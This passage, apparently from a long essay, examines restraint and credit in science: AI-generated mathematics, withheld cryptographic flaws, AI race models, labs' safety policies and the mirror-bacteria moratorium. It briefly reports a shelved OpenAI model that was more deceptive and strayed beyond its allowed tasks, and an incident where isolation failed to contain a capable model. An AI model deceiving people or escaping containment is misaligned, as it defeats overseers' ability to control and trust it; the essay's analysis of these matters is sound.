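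Mathematicians can, however, withdraw their goodwill. Terence Tao, who had appeared in a promotional video for OpenAI months earlier, now wrote with mixed feelings about "that infamous advertisement". OpenAI withdrew its sponsorship of a mathematics event at Caltech on 10 September after researchers criticised it. Such losses are a kind of sanction, though probably a small one for a company that wants to lead the whole industry.

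Some mathematicians disagreed with the declaration. Timothy Nguyen, who works at Google DeepMind, predicted that the medallists' objections would not age well. He wrote that mathematicians have already had to accept computer-assisted proofs and arguments too long for any one person to absorb, and that they could interpret AI proofs together in the same way. His employer competes in this race, but he is right about the history. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, declined to sign and published his reasons (Gowers, 2026, *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter*).

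### The October release and credit for AI proofs

On 6 October OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems. It did so on the recommendation of an advisory group that included Gowers and the physicist Edward Witten, according to *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the papers fully solved about 63 per cent of the problems and settled special cases of another 27 per cent. It puts the average computing time at about three hours per result and very roughly estimates the cost at $100 to $1,000 per result.

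Only ten of the proofs came with the prompts that had produced them, well short of the disclosure the Leiden Declaration had called for. By 10 October OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for new mathematics, and 42 per cent of the results came with a complete Lean check. Haste harmed the writing more than the mathematics. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, found the paper so badly written that nobody could read it without help from AI.

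The release also scooped many people at once. Andrew Granville, a 64-year-old number theorist, had spent decades trying to prove that certain exceptions to the expected behaviour of prime numbers do not exist. He told Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* that seeing the proof was "quite emotional". Other mathematicians then competed to find the simplest version of it. Ben Green of Oxford worked out an elegant one in conversation with an OpenAI model and wrote that "no human originality is claimed". Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate, shortened the proof to three pages.

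Strevens argues that a second success is worth little. His argument is weaker when a computer has checked the first proof but hardly anybody understands it, because a later, readable proof is then worth a lot. The attention Green and Barreto received suggests that mathematicians will reward such a proof.

AI also makes ties more likely, because rivals can use the same model. Scientific American reports that two groups of computer scientists posted proofs on the same day after hearing the same open question at a workshop in Berkeley. Both groups credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Giving all the credit to whichever group posted a few hours earlier would make little sense.

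The most famous case is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that the zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers, apart from some trivial ones, all have a real part of exactly ½. OpenAI's October release included a proof that none has a real part above 7/8, a major step. By the end of November there was a full proof, which Newsroom America's *Rumors of AI Factoring Breakthrough Stir Encryption Fears* (2026) credits to Alpöge, working with Claude.

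A named mathematician thus shares the credit with a model, whereas OpenAI attributed its Navier–Stokes proof to "an internal OpenAI system". Alpöge's job makes it hard to separate his share of the credit from his employer's, as was also the case with Bubeck in September. Mathematicians have no settled rule for dividing credit between a person, a model and the company that built it, so for now the companies can largely decide whose name comes first.

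### Cryptographic results that the companies withheld

A method of breaking encryption is more dangerous to publish than a proof about fluids, because encryption protects bank accounts, private messages and hospital records. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI issued a joint statement about weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). Researchers at each company had found them separately in the preceding months while testing unreleased models. The companies said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when.

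Anthropic and OpenAI, which say their models found encryption flaws, have not named any algorithm. They have restricted access to the findings and will not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which American officials had briefed, called the discovery new and valid, according to Constantin's *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (2026).

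This looks like voluntary restraint despite the incentive to be first. Without the dates, outsiders cannot tell which company was first, and neither claimed priority in the statement. Each had also kept quiet for some time when it could have made headlines, and risked someone else announcing the same thing.

But the companies gave up less than an academic would have. The announcement alone showed that their models could find flaws experts had missed, which is most of what a company wants from such a result. They also had their own systems to protect, which both now plan to move to newer encryption by mid-2027, several years earlier than they had planned. Defying the government's advice could have hurt them too. Concern for the public may well have influenced them, but restraint was also in their own interest.

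Anthropic withholds only some results of this kind. In late November it was about to publish an attack on mathematical problems that underlie some newer forms of encryption. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that the attack would be impractical even on the powerful quantum computers it requires, which nobody has yet built. Before publishing an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature system, Anthropic shared it with the system's designers. The company seems to be more secretive about more dangerous results.

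A lab could keep a proof secret for years and still show that it had the result first by posting a hash of the proof, a short code computed from the text. Anyone who later sees the proof can check that it gives the same code, but nobody can practically work backwards from the code to the text. Before the November paper appeared, Charles Hoskinson, one of the people Anthropic had briefed, posted a hash of its title, which let him prove later that he had known it. Somebody soon recovered the title by using AI models to guess likely titles until one matched, but a long proof would be far too hard to guess.

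Withholding a method may protect the public only briefly. In March 2026 Google published an estimate that a quantum computer could break a common type of encryption with about a twentieth of the hardware experts had thought necessary. It withheld the detailed design to avoid giving attackers a blueprint, BeInCrypto reports. Other researchers soon rediscovered what Google had withheld, according to EtherWorld's *Researchers Crack Google's Hidden Shor Optimization*.

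OpenAI and Anthropic revealed less than Google because they did not name the algorithms. But every other lab now knows there is something to find, and in September a mistaken rumour was enough to make OpenAI set thousands of agents to work.

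## AI companies and safety promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI spent money and lost some goodwill by pursuing the Navier–Stokes problem in response to a rumour. AI companies also compete to build the most capable models, and a hasty decision in that race could hurt people outside it. OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a voluntary policy on the safeguards they will have in place before training or releasing more dangerous models. By February 2026, both had made parts of these policies depend on what their rivals do.

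### A race in which precautions cost speed

Researchers described the problem before either company existed. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Capability mostly decides the race when µ is large, but when µ is small, a weaker team can overtake a stronger one by dropping precautions.

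A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, while at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, so that all of them choose the same s. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth se. The cost is an extra ε of disaster risk whenever it wins, which happens one time in n. No team wants to change its choice when the gain, εse/µ, equals the cost, ε/n. That gives

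s = µ/(en),

with an upper limit of 1. Safety falls as the number of teams or the enmity rises.

Armstrong and colleagues derive similar formulas for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With µ = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
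| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

The figures in the table are not forecasts. At µ = 1, a team gains as much by dropping every precaution as by going from the least capable to the most capable. A larger µ lowers every figure that is not already zero.

In this model, the race is always safest when no team knows where any team stands. When every team can see the others, the leader takes only as many precautions as its lead allows. Its safety level is Δ/e, where Δ is its lead over the second team, so a leader with a rival close behind takes hardly any precautions.

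The other results have exceptions. Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against a large field. At e = 0.5 and µ = 6, going from two teams to five cuts the risk from about 2 per cent to 0.5 per cent.

### Later models and an experiment

In *Racing to the Precipice*, a team that skips precautions suffers only if it wins and the disaster happens. *To regulate or not* (2019) divides the race into many rounds. In each round, a team either spends resources on precautions or skips them and moves faster, and the more often it skips them, the more likely it is to suffer a setback of its own. Caution is easier to maintain in this race because the team that takes the risk also bears it. This model might describe a company whose product fails embarrassingly,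 but not one whose AI harms everybody.

*Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) adds a chance that outsiders discover the skipped precautions, in which case nobody adopts the product and the team earns nothing. This risk works like the expected sanction in the two-lab example. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds to the original model a promise by companies to share any enormous profits. Losing the race would then be less bad for a company, which has much the same effect as lowering e.

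More recently, researchers have studied whether companies would keep an agreement to slow down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance and a disaster would hurt both. The firms race forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep a slower pace.

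Fudenberg and Koh ask a different question from *Racing to the Precipice*, which is why their last result seems to contradict its finding that ignorance is safest. In *Racing to the Precipice*, the teams cannot make agreements, and knowing that a rival is close only tempts them to cut corners. Firms that are trying to slow down together need to see what the others are doing, because otherwise each may suspect the other of secretly speeding up. Armstrong and colleagues also warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

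In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often. Participants also took account of what their opponent had just done, and their attitudes to risk alone did not explain their choices. The game is very different from decision-making in a company, but it lets researchers vary who is ahead, which they cannot do with real companies.

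### The clauses about rivals

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require. If the safeguards were not ready in time, Anthropic would have to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" (quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*).

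OpenAI's equivalent is its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) added a clause stating that "we may adjust our requirements" if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had really changed, and would announce any adjustment publicly. It would also have to judge that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than, presumably, the rival's.

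The conditions would stop OpenAI from simply copying a careless rival, and the promise to announce any change lets outsiders object. But OpenAI's own leaders decide whether the conditions are met. One critic wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the document "isn't much of a commitment". OpenAI does not seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause. The clause may be changed or removed, because by August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework.

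Anthropic went further on 24 February 2026 with the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which separates what the company will do whatever happens from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The policy recommends that any developer of highly capable models make a strong argument that those models will not cause a catastrophe, but it says of its industry-wide recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It keeps the promise to pause in only two situations.

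Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has, or will soon have, a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor is about to match it. It will then delay as long as necessary to contain the risk, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead. In the second, every competitor with a similarly capable model can show that it has contained the risk. If even one cannot, this second promise does not apply. Otherwise, Anthropic will at least match their precautions, and delay development until it can do so.

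### Why Anthropic dropped the promise to pause

Anthropic's main argument is that what matters to society is the total risk from all developers. If one company paused while the others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the company that paused could no longer do safety research. According to the policy, this situation had not yet arisen.

Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons in a post on the same day. Its tests could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but these results did not prove that the risk was high. By the time longer laboratory trials ended, more powerful models were available. Governments had been slow to act, and no company could put some of the planned safeguards in place alone. For example, the research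 organisation RAND describes the security needed to keep the most capable state hackers from stealing a model as "currently not possible".

Many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that some now considered all AI companies' safety commitments worthless, and asks why anyone else should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. The Wall Street Journal blamed competitive pressure, an explanation he thought oversimplified but not wrong. In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly and before the rule had forced it to stop, and the policy had always allowed revisions. Anthropic (2026) clarified on 2 April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should.

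Competition clearly contributed to the change. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". A company may find it more comfortable to blame its rivals than to admit that it wants the revenue, so this explanation needs other support. The other reasons for the change, unclear tests and missing safeguards, provide that support. They are reasons to give up a pause only for a company that cannot wait, and a company with no rivals could have waited for the laboratory trial to finish or for somebody to invent better security.

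On paper, Anthropic's promise to delay while in the lead also means that it would show restraint if its rivals were further behind. The promise closely resembles the leader's rule in *Racing to the Precipice*, where precautions grow with the lead. But Anthropic judges for itself whether its lead is significant, and a company that fears its rivals will rarely feel sure that it is.

### What OpenAI held back

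OpenAI's conduct later in 2026 is the best evidence that a company can show restraint in a close race. In July it had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the incident showed that isolating a highly capable model in a closed computing environment was not enough to contain it. OpenAI responded with closer monitoring, which added about 20 per cent in computing overhead (Constantin, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, 2026). It paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, the same month in which it chased a rumoured mathematical proof.

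Reuters reported on 28 September (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in tests of alignment, which check whether a model does what people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to the tasks it was allowed to do. The same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of any leading model before continuing one of the main stages of its training.

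A company gives up more by shelving a finished model than by making a promise about future ones. But a model that deceives its users is also a bad product, and a second security incident could have driven away OpenAI's customers or brought in regulators. The delay was also fairly short, since the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in mid-November. OpenAI probably did hold back out of concern for safety, but it also had some commercial reasons to do so.

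OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, also says that stricter requirements are slowing the company's releases. This is plausible, because monitoring uses computing power and failed tests mean more work. Outsiders cannot tell how much slower the releases are, because they don't know what OpenAI's schedule would otherwise have been. The company also had a reason to stress the delays, because it was about to ask its rivals to accept limits too.

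### A common limit and ways around it

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested in November 2026 that AI companies adopt common limits on how capable their models can be. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up human control, and that every leading lab should make the same commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) explains that Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful labs do not fall behind. The two said that OpenAI's pause in September had come "at a real competitive cost".

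They left out most of what would make such an agreement work. Their post does not specify the first limit, name anyone to check that companies respect it, or propose a penalty for exceeding it.

They favour perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of ten means the model's uncertainty about the next piece of text is the same as in a choice among ten equally likely options. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and a lower loss is better. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures although they give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. He acknowledged this in a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026). According to *Racing to the Precipice*, this kind of openness would usually make the race more dangerous. But rivals could hardly reach an agreement without it.

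Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss figures, but he saw three problems with using loss as a limit.

Loss depends only on the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. It does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and learns from what succeeds. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) reproduces some of Kaplan's examples.

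| OpenAI model | Loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against going below a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable.

A company can also change its measured loss by organising the training or formatting the test differently, so one close to a limit could make its model look weaker than it is. Because companies measure loss on their own code, others can compare how fast their figures fall but not the figures themselves. An inspector would have to decide whether an odd figure was a trick or an honest difference in method, and a company that expected to win that argument would risk little by cheating.

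Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Companies could then comply with the limit and still race each other.

Anthropic would rather combine several measures: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. This would close the largest gap in OpenAI's proposal, but Anthropic could again struggle to tell whether its models had crossed a threshold, which is partly why it gave up its fixed thresholds in February. Perplexity can at least be measured as a number. The two companies agree that they should share data, but neither has said at what point it would stop.

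### The antitrust problem

American antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict trade. It is aimed mainly at companies that fix prices or divide up customers, but an agreement to delay better products can also leave customers worse off. Chatbot subscribers made this argument when they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026. They alleged that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press article *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*.

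The suit may well fail, because several executives can favour a slower pace without having agreed on one, and Altman's position that month was mild. He backed safety evaluations, outside auditors and shared standards, but said pacing did not mean stopping innovation (Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*). But even an unsuccessful suit can make lawyers nervous about the next meeting.

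A company may lawfully decide on its own to slow down, but if it and its rivals promise each other to do so, that might count as an illegal agreement. Scientists who paused gene-splicing or flu research together hardly had this problem, because they were not selling competing products. Under its February policy, Anthropic reacts to what competitors do without asking them for a promise, which is legally safer. Pachocki's proposal may also be safer, since each company would adopt the common limits individually.

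Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work did not need to wait for one. That November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would help companies that want to exchange safety information, but it might not be enough for an agreement to hold back products, which is closer to what antitrust law exists to prevent.

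There is also a deeper conflict with competition policy. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* cites a 2026 model in which splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed. Competition authorities usually want more firms, to protect customers and keep power from concentrating in a few hands. Altman and Brockman make the same case for competition in *People must remain in control of the future*, the OpenAI post in which they proposed limits.

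### Revenue, investors and national rivalry

A structural biologist who comes second loses some citations, while an AI company that falls behind may lose customers, and with them the revenue and investment that pay for its next model. One delay can therefore lead to another. The company can also recover in a way that a scooped scientist cannot, because customers will switch to a better model no matter who built the first one. *Racing to the Precipice* models a race with a single finish, but AI companies keep competing after each release, so a company that gives up a few weeks loses ground on one model and can still compete on the next.

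Governments also add to the pressure. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that officials might accept a risk of 10 per cent or more of losing control of an AI if the alternative was to lag behind a rival state. A race between the United States and China would also encourage secrecy and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Anthropic has complained that governments had come to put competitiveness ahead of safety, which suggests that national rivalry already affects companies by making regulation less likely.

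No study seems to have measured how much each of these motives contributes. The companies' own texts don't help much, because the clauses that loosen their promises refer to other developers without distinguishing American rivals from Chinese ones, or lost revenue from lost prestige. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* comes closest. It estimates how much of the obstacle to slowing down comes from impatience for the benefits, from the harm that each company's risk does to others, and from the contest itself, but it bases these estimates on a calibrated model rather than on observations of companies.

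Participants in the experiment on falling behind had no investors to satisfy and no foreign power to fear, yet those who were losing still took more risks. Being behind can therefore be enough to weaken caution, though revenue and national rivalry may well make the effect stronger in real companies. A better test would compare how cautious a company is with models it plans to sell and with those it keeps for research, where prestige matters but sales do not. Outsiders would need internal safety records to make that comparison, and the companies publish only parts of them.

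## Mirror-image bacteria and a warning before any race

AI companies began to discuss common limits when they were already close rivals. Biologists tried to set a limit at a much earlier stage. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), published in *Science* that December, called for nobody to create mirror-image bacteria, which do not exist and which no laboratory was close to making. Some of its 38 authors had hoped to make one themselves. Nobody had a lead to protect, whereas the gene-splicing researchers of 1974 and the flu researchers of 2012 already had working methods when they paused.

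### What a mirror-image bacterium would be

A left hand has the same parts as a right hand, but it won't fit into a right-hand glove however you turn it. Many molecules also come in left- and right-handed versions, a property called chirality. Life uses almost exclusively one version of its most important molecules, and nobody knows why. Cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids, and DNA and RNA from right-handed units.

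A mirror-image bacterium would have the opposite version of every chiral molecule in an ordinary bacterium. In isolation, it should work just as well. Evolution could not turn an ordinary bacterium into a mirror-image one, or the reverse, because it works in small steps and cannot reverse all of a cell's molecules at once.

A mirror-image bacterium could be dangerous because the immune system might not detect it. Immune cells detect bacteria with receptors that fit molecules of a particular shape, and most of these receptors might not fit the mirror versions. *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* (Ornes, 2026) reports that Timothy Hand, an immunologist at the University of Pittsburgh, was not worried at first, because mammals can make antibodies against any shape. He changed his mind when he looked at the steps before antibody production. The body first has to notice the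 invader, and it does so largely with chiral receptors, so a mirror bacterium that entered through a small wound might multiply unchecked.

Outside the body, viruses called phages kill many bacteria. Jack Szostak, a Nobel laureate and one of the 38 authors, told Harvard Magazine (*The Dangers of Mirror Life*, 2025) that he was "absolutely 100 percent sure" mirror bacteria would resist all normal phages. Many single-celled predators that eat bacteria might also be unable to digest mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues compare mirror bacteria to an invasive species with few natural enemies, and say they might repeatedly infect people, animals and crops.

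Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota, expects any such spread to be very slow. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Make Mirror Life*, she said she would bet on ordinary life finding a way to eat mirror bacteria, but was unwilling to take the risk.

### From a grant to a warning

Chemists reported the first mirror-image protein in 1992. Other chemists, at Purdue University, soon pointed out that a mirror organism would be immune to attack by normal life, but the idea seemed too remote for anyone to pursue.

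In February 2019, about 30 synthetic biologists and ethicists met in Virginia to suggest bold projects for the National Science Foundation (NSF), an American government funder. They chose mirror bacteria as one of the best. John Glass of the J. Craig Venter Institute told Ornes that everybody there thought the idea was cool, and that no immunologist was present. The NSF gave $4 million to four researchers, including Adamala, to explore it. Chinese and German government funders also supported work in mirror biology.

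The doubts came from outside the field. In 2019, Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker interested in catastrophic risks, began funding research by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt. In February 2022 Esvelt described his fears about mirror life to David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, hoping Relman would find a mistake. Relman consulted other experts with the same hope. By early 2024 a larger group, which included Adamala, was trying to disprove that mirror cells would be catastrophic. They failed, according to the biologist Vaughn Cooper, who told The New York Times (2024), "We've all done our best to shoot it down."

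Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, paid for Esvelt's early work, helped bring the researchers together, and supports the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a nonprofit that organises much of the discussion. A funder that looks for catastrophic risks is likely to find some, but most of the 38 authors report that they were sceptical at first, and those who had wanted to build a mirror cell had good reason to look for a flaw in the argument.

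The researchers could have dropped the work without telling anyone. Adamala said in her interview with The Cognitive Revolution that another scientist might then have found the same idea just as attractive. She and her colleagues also considered going straight to governments and frightening them into regulation. They decided to persuade other scientists first, because they thought rules would not work without scientists' support.

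### What the 38 authors asked for

Adamala and colleagues estimated that the ability to create mirror life was "likely at least a decade away" and would need large investments and major technical advances. *The story of mirror life* (2025) reports other estimates, which range from 10 to 50 years.

They recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria or other mirror organisms unless compelling evidence showed they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. They said that research with that goal should not be permitted, and that funders should announce they would not pay for it. They made no exception for bacteria with built-in safeguards, because laboratories have accidents and somebody else could remove the safeguards. They also wanted to stop work on some of the most advanced components, and suggested that governments consider monitoring sales of certain materials.

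Adamala and colleagues did not ask for new restrictions on making mirror-image molecules for medicine. These molecules cannot reproduce. They last longer in the body because natural enzymes cannot easily break them down, and some are already in clinical trials. The group also wanted much of the research on synthetic cells of ordinary handedness to continue, and encouraged studies of how the immune system reacts to mirror molecules.

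This amounts to a proposal for a moratorium that might never end. The most direct evidence of safety would come from studying a mirror bacterium, but the moratorium would forbid making one. Studies of separate molecules can reduce the uncertainty, but they may never be convincing enough to lift the moratorium.

### What Adamala gave up and gained

The grant for the mirror-cell project was one of the first Adamala received as head of her own laboratory. She had been very excited about the project, and told The New York Times that a mirror cell would have been "a second tree of life". Whoever made one would have become famous. She and her colleagues chose not to renew the grant.

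Adamala had made little progress, partly because the pandemic delayed the work, so she gave up the chance of a result rather than one she already had. She could also keep most of her research programme. Her laboratory is still trying to build synthetic cells from ordinary molecules, which would be a famous first too.

Scientists rarely get credit for experiments they abandon, but Adamala got a paper in *Science* and much praise. Filippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London who was not involved, told The New York Times that going public in this way was "a role model of responsible science". The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so other scientists cite it under Adamala's name.

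She probably did not stop in order to earn this credit. She told Ornes she was embarrassed not to have raised the risks first. Still, other scientists can see from the reception that they can give up a prestigious project without losing their standing, at least if they do it publicly and alongside respected colleagues.

Credit for stopping probably also depends on timing. A laboratory that turns down a mirror-cell project in 2027 is unlikely to get a paper in *Science* for it. The Purdue chemists may have warned too early to get credit, since few people paid attention when mirror cells seemed impossible.

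### Why it may have been easy to stop

Nobody has studied why the call met so little resistance from people who wanted to make mirror bacteria. Several features of the field may have helped, but these are hypotheses because there is only one case.

The two-lab example needs a change here, because it concerned a shortcut in a race that both labs were running anyway. Mirror-life researchers are supposed to give up the whole project and do something else. Let A be the credit a lab can expect from its other work. If no rival is trying, a lab that breaks the norm has a chance p of earning the full credit V and faces a sanction c. It gains by breaking the norm when

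pV − c > A,

with V reduced to allow for the wait.

Suppose, for illustration, that V is 100 and the lab has a one in four chance of succeeding in ten years. If the lab discounts future rewards by 5 per cent a year, pV is worth about 15 today. If its other work is worth 10, any sanction above 5 would deter it. Now suppose the goal is a year away and the chance of success is 90 per cent. pV is then worth about 86, and the sanction has to exceed 76.

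In 2024 the goal was distant and uncertain, which kept the left-hand side small. The expected benefits were modest too. Mirror bacteria might have produced mirror-image drugs, but chemists can make those molecules in other ways. No company was selling a product that depended on mirror bacteria, so, as Adamala pointed out, nobody had billions of dollars to lose.

The warning may have raised the sanction because leaders of the field wrote it, including Szostak, Glass, the Harvard geneticist George Church and the genome pioneer Craig Venter. A young researcher who defied them could expect trouble with grants, papers and jobs. The warning's writers also left so much related research alone that those who stopped still had good projects to move to, which raised A.

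But perhaps the researchers stopped simply because they were afraid. Someone who thinks an experiment might kill most of humanity has enough reason to give it up without the threat of losing a grant. The norm may also have had little effect, since the work is so difficult that few laboratories would have attempted it anyway. The best evidence that it had some effect is that funders were paying for early work in 2019, and Adamala and her colleagues then gave it up.

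### Chemists who want to go further

Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China leads one of the main laboratories working on mirror-image molecules. In a September comment for *Nature*, Zhu (2025) agreed that a ban on creating anything, of either handedness, that could endanger people or the environment "should be uncontroversial". But he objected to restricting basic research over an organism that is "well beyond the reach of present-day science". His group had taken nearly four years to make a single large piece of mirror protein, and a cell has hundreds to thousands of different components, many of which nobody has yet characterised.

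The sharpest disagreement is over the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Zhu's group has been trying to make a simplified mirror version since 2016 and is still years away. Zhu thinks it could greatly speed up the search for new drugs. Adamala and Glass would stop before the mirror ribosome because they fear it would bring researchers too close to making a mirror organism. Michael Kay, a University of Utah biochemist who signed the *Science* article and develops mirror-image drugs, was still undecided in late 2025 but considered blanket bans too blunt.

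These positions fit the idea that restraint is easiest before anyone has a lead. Scientists largely agree about mirror bacteria, which nobody is close to making, but not about mirror ribosomes, which one laboratory has spent years working on. Zhu would lose far more than Adamala if researchers ruled out making the ribosome. He may still be right, because his work with the molecules also puts him in a good position to judge how far they are from a living cell.

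Zhu proposes a later checkpoint, with governments waiting until somebody has assembled an ordinary living cell from its parts before they write rules against dangerous mirror organisms. He thinks there would still be time, because a mirror cell would be much harder to make. But by then some laboratories would probably be ahead of others and have more to lose from a ban. Sebastian Oehm, who signed the *Science* article and co-founded a company that works on mirror proteins, gives another reason to act sooner. In *"Mirror life is a very, very bad idea"*, he told BBC Science Focus that if the line is drawn just before the worst outcome, even a small violation puts the world at risk.

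### Scientists who doubt the danger

Andrew Ellington, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, said in Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* that mirror bacteria would be at "a gross competitive disadvantage" and would not survive well. More recently he put them at "about position 382" on his list of threats to humanity, though he wants the discussion to continue. The signers reply that a mirror bacterium could live on simple nutrients that have no handedness, but nobody knows how well it would compete for them.

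David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, questions the immunology. He points out in BBC Science Focus that short chains of mirror amino acids have provoked strong immune responses in some animal studies. He also thinks that several common antibiotics would work on mirror bacteria and that chemists could make mirror versions of others. He expects drug-resistant germs to be the greater threat.

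Some ordinary bacteria have capsules that contain right-handed amino acids, and the body can make antibodies against them. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* concludes from this that mammals would not be completely defenceless. But a stronger kind of antibody response requires cells to cut proteins into pieces first, and they probably could not cut mirror proteins. Cooper and Sweere (2026), in *Microbial Primer*, acknowledge that some of the body's chemical defences work regardless of handedness, though it is unclear what would switch them on if the body had not detected an infection. The computer simulations in *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* count against Perrin on antibiotics.

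Some sceptics have a commercial interest. The founder of a company that develops mirror-image drugs, quoted in Wikipedia's *Mirror-image life*, calls most of the concerns "overblown". But Gigi Gronvall, the Johns Hopkins biosecurity specialist who criticised the 2026 rules on pathogen research, also thought it too early to ban research or funding, and she has no obvious stake in such drugs.

The sceptics have shown that the worst case is uncertain, which the signers admit, but not that it is impossible. Few sceptics want to make a mirror bacterium, so the disagreement about the danger matters mainly for deciding how much other research to restrict.

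### Meetings, funders and governments in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 scientists met again at Asilomar, 50 years after the conference there on gene splicing. Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Some of them wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist whose long-term goal was still to create it, but that "scientific self-restraint is not enough".

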